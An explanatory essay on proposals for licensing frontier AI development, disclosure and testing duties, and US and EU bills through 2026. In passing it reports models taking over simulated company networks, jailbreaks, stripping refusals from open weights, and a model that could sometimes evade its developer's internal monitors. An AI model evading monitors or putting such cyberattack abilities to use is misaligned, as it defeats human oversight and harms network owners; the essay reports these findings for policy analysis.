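# Licences for AI development, and whether disclosure rules discourage safety testing

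## Licences, disclosure duties and safety tests: the terms of the dispute

A licence for AI development is a government permission that a company needs to lawfully train or release certain AI models. A disclosure duty leaves the company free to do both but requires it to reveal specified information, such as how it trained a model or what its safety tests found. Since 2023, legislators in the United States and the European Union have considered both kinds of rule for a small group of very capable systems. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that American lawmakers have long favoured disclosure and that its proponents see it as light-touch regulation. One objection is that disclosure may discourage safety testing, because a company that has to publish bad results may choose not to run the tests.

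### Frontier models and how developers release them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing computer code, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators mostly use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models from 10²⁵, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Compute is only a stand-in for danger, so the European AI Office may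 also designate a smaller model that it judges to pose a systemic risk.

The developer of a model is the company that trains it, as distinct from companies that build products on it. The model first learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text and other data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Sam Altman (2023), chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, compared the result to auto-complete on a smartphone, at a much larger scale. In a second stage, people give feedback on the model's answers. The developer uses this feedback to make the model more useful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving its GPT-4 model before offering it to the public in March 2023.

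Developers commonly let paid testers and their own staff use a model before releasing it widely, which blurs the line between development and deployment, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out. A developer can then keep the weights and sell access to the model as a service, which lets it watch for misuse and cut off a customer. It can also open the service in stages. In September 2026 OpenAI restricted access to the strongest cyber tools of its GPT-6 Astra model while preparing a broader launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Or the developer can publish the weights, as the Beijing company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, which others can now run on their own machines, TechInformed reports. Nobody can recall copies of published weights, so an order to withdraw such a model has much less force.

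### Safety tests, safety frameworks and system cards

A safety test, also called an evaluation, is an experiment that measures a model's dangerous abilities, its harmful behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports tests of all three kinds. OpenAI measured whether the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. It also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model's conduct was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor's. To test the safeguards, it tried to break them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

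To test AI models for one dangerous ability, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, built a simulated company network named "The Last Ones" and told models to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Testers give a model access to the network and count the steps it completes before it has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes. In April 2026 the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, was the first to take over the whole network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

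The institute concluded from this that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. The test did not establish whether it could attack a well-defended network, because the simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

By December the institute had moved on to a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026); the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had switched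 off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures ability and is little guide to what a customer could get the public version to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A law that made developers publish scores without the test conditions would therefore give the public a poor idea of the danger.

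A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It typically names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them and describes the protections a model needs once it crosses one. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Under it, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model. Its framework allowed this, and the company itself had set both the threshold and the remedy.

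Safety test results reach the public mainly through the system card, a report published with a model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, sets out the evaluations the company ran before release. System cards can include unfavourable findings. In the card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents found in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI also volunteered that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors under adversarial conditions.

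### Four kinds of rule

Much of the argument about regulation is confused because people use one word for several rules. Harrow, an imaginary developer, has trained a model above the legal compute threshold and plans to sell access to it next month. Its staff ran a simulated network attack like the one above, and the model took over the network in four out of ten attempts. They also found a way past the safeguard meant to stop customers from asking for this kind of help.

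**Registration** is a duty to tell government that an activity is taking place, without needing its approval. Harrow must file a notice with an agency, pay any fee and keep the entry up to date. Guha and colleagues found that most proposals for AI registers would ask for the model's size and architecture and an account of its training. The agency gains a list of models that may later need its attention, and it may fine Harrow for failing to file. It cannot hold up the launch, and Harrow need not mention the attack unless the form includes a question about tests.

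Under a **disclosure duty** Harrow must give specified information to the public (public disclosure) or only to an official body (confidential disclosure). Guha and colleagues instead call it disclosure when information goes to the public and registration when it goes to government. For the question of testing, though, what a firm must reveal matters more than who receives it. A firm that sends an agency its test results in confidence reveals far more than one that only announces a new model. If the duty covers test results, Harrow must report the four successes and the broken safeguard, and government may punish it for leaving them out or lying about them. The launch can still go ahead on the planned date, although customers, journalists and legislators may react to a published result, and officials may use their other powers in response to a confidential one.

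If Harrow had never run the simulated attack, a simple duty to disclose results would leave it with nothing to report. Only a **testing duty**, a legal duty to carry out safety tests, would oblige it to find out. The EU's AI Act contains such a duty for the most capable models, CSIS notes, and lets the developer do the evaluation itself. Illinois has approved a law that requires an outside evaluator, whereas California requires developers only to say whether they used one. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) called testing under companies' own policies insufficient and predicted that the law would eventually require third-party tests before wide release. Under a bare testing duty, government may specify the tests, inspect the records and penalise a firm that skips them, but once Harrow has tested properly, it has complied and may launch while keeping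 the result to itself.

A **licence** is permission that the law requires for an activity and that government can refuse or withdraw. Harrow must apply, hand over whatever the agency demands and wait. The agency may grant the licence, or refuse it until Harrow repairs the safeguard. It may also attach conditions, such as giving only vetted security firms the model's full cyber abilities, and may withdraw the licence if the repair fails. Launching without permission would be an offence even if every test had gone well. Guha and colleagues give the example of vaccines. Before any sale, a manufacturer submits its laboratory and clinical studies to the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews them at length and may inspect the factory. Writers on AI sometimes call such a system approval regulation, as *Certified Safe* (2024) does. A licence need not depend on tests, since an agency could base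 its decision on the developer's security or on who the developer is.

Legislators can also set a minimum standard that every model must meet, without requiring firms to get permission first. *AI Model Registries* (2024) treats mandatory standards as separate from licensing, because they govern how firms carry out an activity, while a licence determines who may do it. Under a standard, Harrow could launch without prior approval and would be held responsible afterwards for any breach.

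Real statutes mix these elements, and their labels can be misleading. American law calls its procedure for pesticides "registration", but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits and can reject it, so Guha and colleagues class the procedure as licensing. They add that a disclosure duty can become so expensive that it works like a licence or a ban for smaller firms. A bill can mostly be classified by whether an official may lawfully refuse approval and whether a firm must produce information that it does not already have.

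### How the dispute began

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman asked a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee for regulation of OpenAI's industry. In written testimony, he proposed "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. He also called for internal and external testing before release, and for publication of the results. His request included all four kinds of rule, and he did not suggest that one might undermine another. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told the Senate that a licensing regime was necessary, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to issue the licences.

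Congress enacted none of this, and OpenAI's tone changed. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). Meanwhile, the states turned to disclosure. After California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, California, New York and Illinois adopted laws centred on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

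Control before release then returned in June 2026, when the federal government, without any licensing statute, restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, calls the outcome a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". It also objects that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Disclosure laws now coexist with informal control over releases, and the Senate Commerce Committee has been preparing to consider federal legislation.

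### The deterrence claim

The deterrence claim is that a duty to disclose safety test results leads firms to test less. A firm that fears a bad result can avoid having to disclose it by not running the test.

Critics also object to disclosure for reasons that do not depend on whether it reduces safety testing. Guha and colleagues mention that published details may help people manipulate a system, that paperwork may delay updates that fix a model's faults, and that the cost is harder for small firms to bear than for large ones.

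The claim that disclosure duties discourage safety testing is not by itself an argument for or against licences. Someone who accepts it could want a public agency to test each model and decide on its release, or could want government to leave both testing and publication to the developers.

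## What a licence would cover: research, training, release or the company

A licensing law could cover a line of research, a large training run, the release of a finished model or the company itself. The choice determines when a developer must apply, what evidence it can offer and what a refusal would stop. Most American proposals since 2023 deal with release or with the company's general conduct, and many would not let officials refuse permission.

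### Four things to license

A research licence would cover a particular question or method, whatever the size of the experiment. Congress might, for example, forbid unlicensed work on AI systems that redesign their own training. Applicants would have to explain why the experiment is worth doing and how the laboratory would contain anything dangerous it produces, and an expert panel would probably decide. A researcher who was refused a licence could not legally run the experiment, even with no plan to sell or publish the result. The rule would be hard to enforce because a small experiment needs only a few chips and involves no launch that an inspector might notice.

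Frontier training runs are easier to find, since they need very large data centres. A developer would need a training licence before starting any run that would use more than a stated amount of compute. The applicant cannot submit test results for the model, because it does not exist yet. It can submit its safety framework, its security arrangements, results from smaller models and a schedule for pausing the run to test, so the regulator would judge a plan and a forecast. If the regulator refused, the developer would have to train a smaller model or go to another country.

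A developer applying for a release licence already has a finished model, so the regulator can look at tests of that model and its safeguards, which are much better evidence than is available at earlier stages. By then, however, refusing a licence only keeps the model from customers. It remains on the developer's servers, where employees may go on using it and thieves may try to copy it. The law must also specify whether early access for staff and paid testers counts as release.

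A company licence would resemble a bank's charter. The applicant would have to show that it has competent staff, good security and a working safety framework, and perhaps that its owners are acceptable. An approved company could then train and release several models without applying for each one. Withdrawing the licence would halt all the company's work on frontier models, so an agency might hesitate to withdraw it over one bad test. Many bills use revenue or spending to decide which companies have duties, but they do not create company licences, because those companies can still operate without permission.

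A licence and a power to block also have different effects when officials do nothing, for example because the agency is short of staff. The launch cannot lawfully go ahead if it needs a licence, since an official must approve it first. If officials only have a power to block, the launch is lawful until one of them objects.

### Designs from 2023 to 2025

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework of September 2023 came close to a company licence. Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and developers of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have had to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting, all of which concern how a company runs itself. The body could have audited licence holders. The framework set no compute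 threshold.

The two senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and forbid developers to deploy such a model without taking part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would pay at least $1 million for each day they deployed a model in breach of the rules. But the bill gives the department no power to keep a model off the market because it did badly in the tests. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight. Congress has not passed the bill.

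Academic writers have gone further. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that government might require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. *Certified Safe* proposes approval in stages, for the largest projects only. A developer would need one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. Harrow, the imaginary developer, would have had to defend its plan and its security to get the first approval, and its model's four successful network attacks would have come up at the second. Two approvals let the regulator judge both the plan and the trained model, but the developer has to wait a second time. *Certified Safe* lists regulatory overhead among the main difficulties, along with companies that deploy without permission and the problem of letting harmless models leave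 the process early.

### The companies' plans of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and criticises clause by clause. Under the blueprint, the most capable models would have to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release, which would remain the developer's decision. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

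Altman suggested licensing to the Senate in 2023, but this plan contains none. Khan describes the evaluator as in practice "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement", which seems fair (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). Khan also objects that the deadline rule makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests that a missed deadline could bring a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission to proceed.

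Anthropic's framework followed eight days later. Quartz reports that it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review them. Government could then block or delay a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk. Khan compares the scheme to aviation regulation and says government could also reverse a deployment that had failed its tests.

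On these descriptions, Anthropic proposes a duty to test models and a power to block launches. This is not a licence, because a launch would need no prior approval, but there would be little practical difference if an agency examined every model beforehand and ordered delays freely. By the CSIS count, the proposal's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, instead of 10²⁶, also raises the number of models covered from three to about eighteen, before Anthropic's test of company size removes some of them.

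Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Such a body can write the tests and set the pass marks, but it becomes a licensing authority only if a statute forbids release without its approval.

### The House bills

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act for comment as a discussion draft, which has not entered the legislative process. The licence it proposes is for auditors. CAISI would license private "independent verification organisations" to assess regularly whether a developer's precautions were adequate. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet but opposes passing it as written because it would override too much state law. He also points to a gap in enforcement. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire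 an auditor or for withholding records, but a developer that hired an auditor and provided its records might be free to ignore the auditor's advice.

Obernolte then introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the draft. It applies above 10²⁶ operations and sorts developers by their revenue and AI development costs over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development costs. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

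A laboratory counts as large only if it meets both conditions. One that had spent $8 billion on training but sold nothing would therefore not have to register, publish a safety framework or submit to audits. Anthropic's plan would cover that laboratory because meeting either of its two thresholds is enough.

The FRONTIER Act contains a registration requirement that looks like a licence for training. Under it, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The statement covers only the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, and the bill gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete one. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day.

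The auditing rules do not amount to a licence for developers either. A very large developer must retain a licensed auditor, who reports at least every six months and may recommend corrections. The developer must then describe in writing what it has done or will do about them. The bill provides fines for failing to respond but not for declining to make a correction, so Bullock's complaint about the draft still largely applies.

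Section 8 of the bill does contain a power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the Secretary moved against Harrow, the procedure would run as follows:

- Harrow gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds that the danger leaves no time.
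- A provisional order takes effect on delivery. Harrow has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule on the request within 30 days of receiving it.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new written finding.
- Harrow can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until then, no court may intervene except on a constitutional claim.

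Each breach of an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could bring ten years in prison.

The power is wider than its name suggests. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. "Imminent" means only that this risk is present or impending, so a model could qualify because the risk exists today, even if nobody expects an attack soon. A determined Secretary might keep such a model off the market for one 90-day period after another. Still, Harrow could launch without asking anyone, whereas under a licence it would have to make its case first. If the Secretary did issue an order, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for it at a hearing.

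The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risk, including any requirement to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before training or release. A state licence of that kind would be void, with no federal equivalent to replace it. The bill would limit the President too, by making section 8 the only means of restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

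The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September committee session on the bill and wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 17 September, Saxena reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Congress has not enacted the FRONTIER Act, and the Great American AI Act remains a draft.

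### The Senate proposals

Senate negotiators have been discussing something stronger. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that their bill would create a duty of care, a legal responsibility to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let government block the release of certain models, with a role for the federal courts. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a company could challenge the decision in court. The developer would then have to sue while its model stayed off the market, whereas if government had to persuade a judge first, the launch could go ahead in the meantime.

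The negotiators are John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan reports that by mid-September they had not published a text or settled how much power government would have. Cruz cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, and said in September that the committee might hold one. Public accounts of the proposal describe a power to block, but without a text it is unclear whether the proposal also requires approval in advance.

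Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write safety standards, and no covered model should be released until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets them (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). For the developer this would work like a release licence, because it could not launch a model without the auditor's approval. If that approval is enough, however, a private firm holds the power to refuse a release and officials control it only through the standards, so "compulsory certification" is a more exact name.

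Cantwell's document is a set of principles, and she would need Republican votes to turn it into law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework will help consumers and industry only if it overrides state laws.

| Proposal | What the rule attaches to | Who judges | Effect of a bad result | Licence for developers? |
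|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | The company | Independent federal body | The company gets no licence | Yes |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Training, then release | Regulator | The run or the release cannot go ahead | Yes, at two stages |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Release | Department of Energy | None, if the developer took part | No |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Release | CAISI | The developer publishes the findings and its response | No |
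| Anthropic, June 2026 | Release | Government, using test results | Government may block or delay | No, but a power to block |
| Great American AI Act draft | The company's precautions | Licensed auditor | Recommendations | No |
| FRONTIER Act | The company's precautions; any frontier model in an emergency | Licensed auditor; Secretary of Commerce | Recommendations; suspension | No, but an emergency power to block |
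| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Release | Government and federal courts | Government may block | Not settled |
| Cantwell, October 2026 | Release | Independent auditor | The release cannot go ahead | In effect, through certification |

### Hard cases

A compute threshold stays fixed while training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes slightly more than 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the third year. The FRONTIER Act would stop covering it after one year and Anthropic's plan would stop covering it after three, although it would be as good at attacking networks as before.

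The FRONTIER Act deals with this badly. It directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking more efficient methods into account, but then allows the threshold only to be raised. European law is more flexible because the AI Office can designate a smaller model. Congress could copy that power for a release licence. The power would be less useful for a training licence, since nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use.

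Open weights make it harder to decide who counts as a developer. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and spends another 10²² on removing its refusals. Under the FRONTIER Act, the original run counts towards the total, so the altered model is a frontier model. It is less clear whether the start-up is a frontier developer, because the definition covers an entity that "has trained" such a model and the start-up did only about one thirty-thousandth of the training. If it is one, it must publish a report when it releases the model, but it is far too small to have to register. Anthropic's plan would exempt it entirely because of its size.

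An emergency order might not help. By default, an order extends to modified versions of the model it names and to later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. But it binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights months earlier. The Secretary could issue a separate order against the start-up if it counts as a frontier developer, but could do little about copies abroad. Cantwell's framework calls for specialised standards for open models but does not specify who would have to meet them after someone has changed the weights.

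Now suppose that Harrow sells nothing and uses its model for its own research. A release licence would never apply, and neither would OpenAI's evaluation before public release. OpenAI's blueprint does separately call for certified assessors to look at highly capable models in internal use. A training licence would have applied once, before anyone knew what the model could do.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use more thoroughly than the plans that concentrate on release. Its duty to publish a report begins only when outsiders get the model for use rather than testing. However, a large developer's safety framework must cover the decision to use a model internally, and the developer must send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months. If the company is very large, the auditor must also assess internal use. The Secretary can suspend internal use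 in an emergency, which a pure release licence would not allow.

A university experiment would fall outside almost all of these rules. A laboratory that ran 64 chips for 30 days, with each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would use about 6.6 × 10²² operations. That is about 1/150 of Anthropic's threshold and 1/1,500 of the FRONTIER Act's. The laboratory could train a small model to deceive its overseers, to study how deception arises, without telling anyone in government.

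None of the nine proposals in the table would require a licence for research as such, though a few touch on it. Cantwell wants heightened review of systems that can improve themselves, and OpenAI wants developers to share measurements of how far AI is speeding up AI development. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act extends to development, so the Secretary could halt an experiment on a frontier model. These provisions apply only to covered models or covered developers. If a university laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, it could publish the method without permission. Other developers could then build a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations with only 5 × 10²⁵, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

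## The arguments for and against licensing

Most advocates of licensing want government to approve a frontier model before its release. Their case rests on five premises:

1. Some frontier models can cause severe harm.
2. Nobody can undo that harm once a model is out.
3. Developers would not bear its full cost, so they will take more risk than the public would accept.
4. A government agency can tell dangerous models from safe ones well enough.
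5. Stopping the dangerous models is worth the delay to the others.

The argument depends on all five claims. Someone who accepts the first three but doubts that an agency could judge models might prefer a duty to test or stricter liability. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting on behalf of the centre-left think tank Third Way. Much of the opposition comes from free-market groups.

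### Severe harm that nobody can undo

The best support for the first premise comes from cybersecurity tests like the AI Security Institute's, in which recent models took over simulated company networks. No AI-enabled catastrophe has followed, and Sexton concedes that catastrophic harm was "still theoretical" in August 2026, though the abilities that could cause it already existed. According to the law professor Nita Farahany's summary of his views, the scholar Ho objects that policymakers do not understand the technology and have no good evidence for favouring either open or closed models. He proposes that they collect reports of actual harm, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines.

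Incident reports are useful when harms are frequent and small, but they give no warning of a first catastrophe. The FDA collects them in addition to approving drugs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments usually act only after a disaster. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, was created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that a system more intelligent than people might leave no chance to learn from the first accident. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where testers can measure the relevant abilities, than for loss of control, which Mark and Scher expect some courts to find too abstract.

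The second premise is strongest for models with published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that these "cannot be meaningfully controlled" after publication. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after a government order. It is harder to reverse what customers have already done with the model, which may include stealing data, designing a pathogen or training a copy on its answers. Even so, a government that can halt a hosted model quickly has less need to approve it in advance, so irreversibility supports a licence for publishing weights much more strongly than a licence for selling access.

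### Who pays, and whether liability is enough

Suppose that an imaginary developer, Harrow, is worth $100 billion and would earn an extra $500 million by launching now instead of repairing its broken safeguard first. Launching now carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, so the expected damage is $2 billion, four times the gain. But the courts could collect at most $100 billion from Harrow, so its expected liability is only $100 million. Harrow therefore does better by launching, even though the public does worse. Economists call a firm in this position judgment-proof.

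Opponents of licensing think that developers already have enough reason to be careful. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) cites Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public after its own tests showed how well it could attack software. Anthropic gave a small group of firms access so that they could strengthen their defences. Lyons argues that reputation and commercial interest encourage such caution, and that lawsuits add to the pressure and reveal which uses of AI injure people. He admits that the process is "slower and messier" than licensing.

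Others say that existing law and voluntary tests are sufficient. In 2023 the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity noted in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* that four federal agencies had just promised to enforce their existing rules against AI companies. Londono, of the Cato Institute, argues in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that voluntary guidelines and voluntary tests at CAISI already let government deal with the risks.

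Liability suits harms that are common, traceable and small enough for the developer to pay for, such as defamation or bad financial advice. For these harms it has an advantage over a licence, because a court can examine what happened while a regulator has to predict it. It fails for the rare catastrophe in the Harrow example, because the damage occurs before anyone can sue and is twenty times what the company owns. Compulsory insurance would reduce that shortfall only by as much as insurers were willing to pay. The four agencies deal mainly with matters such as consumer protection and employment discrimination, and criminal law against hacking is easier to apply to the attacker than to the company whose model helped.

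Sexton replies that developers "can walk away at any time" from voluntary tests. In the Mythos episode, one developer held back a dangerous model when it could afford to, but a developer that was losing customers to its rivals might decide otherwise. Still, liability and licensing are compatible, provided that the statute does not let a company use its licence as a defence in a lawsuit.

### What other licensing agencies can measure

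Sexton compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, all of which he says the United States vets before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and no agency has to approve a new model before sale. Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants do need approval, and Mark and Scher use all three as models for AI.

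| Product | Stages of approval | What the regulator can measure | What an AI regulator lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Laboratory studies, trials on people, agency review, monitoring after sale | How often a fixed dose helps or harms patients | Test conditions that resemble everything users and attackers will try |
| Aircraft | Approval of the design, then of production | The loads a part withstands and how often it fails | Separate parts with known failure rates |
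| Nuclear plant | Construction permit, then operating licence | The estimated yearly chance of core damage, against a benchmark of about 1 in 10,000 | An agreed list of the ways an accident could begin |

Lyons objects that "AI models are not drugs". He argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed and scientists can estimate its risks, whereas a language model responds to an almost endless range of inputs and may fail in ways that nobody has thought of. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000, because a more common reaction would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of not appearing (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This works because the patients in the trial resemble later patients. A tester cannot draw the same conclusion about a model after 3,000 failed jailbreaks, because attackers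 search for a prompt that works, rather than picking prompts at random, and can then share it.

Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone could not establish a rate that low, so engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the figures. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. An AI developer cannot multiply the failure rates of its safeguards in this way, because a prompt that gets past the model's own safeguards may also get past the filter that checks its answers.

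These difficulties rule out certifying that a model is safe in general, but a licence could have a narrower purpose. An agency concerned with catastrophe needs to know whether a model can take over a defended network or help a novice make a weapon, and whether the safeguards stop customers from using that ability. It does not need to predict every wrong answer, including the hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, that Lyons says developers cannot eliminate. If a model succeeds at one of the dangerous tasks in a test, that is good evidence of danger, but if it fails, the testers may simply not have found the right way to prompt it.

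Mark and Scher compare AI with nuclear reactors, which must have features that prevent accidents. They suggest counterparts for AI, such as air-gapping (keeping a computer off outside networks) and protection against theft of the weights. Inspectors can check these today, so a licence based on security and on a few dangerous abilities would be feasible before anyone agrees on what makes a model safe.

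But American law has no such standard. Mark and Scher call OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks "incomplete but ready templates". The federal government had not published its own framework for reviewing models as of October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Funding is another obstacle. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too small for systematic testing, and wants at least $100 million a year.

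### The cost of delay and mistakes

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The agency's tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous models but wrongly fail 10 per cent of the safe ones. On average, the agency refuses 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two refusals in three are mistakes.

The scheme could still be worthwhile. If waiting for a decision costs $50 million per model and each wrongful refusal costs a further $1 billion, the scheme costs $14.5 billion in total. It pays for itself if each dangerous model it stops would have caused more than about $3.2 billion in damage. If the tests catch only half the dangerous models, the break-even figure rises to $5.8 billion. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the fifth premise depends on the fourth, because an agency with poor tests imposes nearly the same costs and prevents much less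 harm.

Licensing agencies can also be very slow. Sexton, who favours vetting, notes that developers release frontier models every few months while the FDA can take years to act, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. In a Brookings commentary, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose requiring a licence for every frontier model, based on an independent audit. If the government did not decide within a set time, the law would treat the model as approved. American merger law sets a similar deadline. The proposed deadline would limit delays but, like OpenAI's deadline rule, would be weakest as a safeguard when the agency was busiest.

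### Protection for large incumbents

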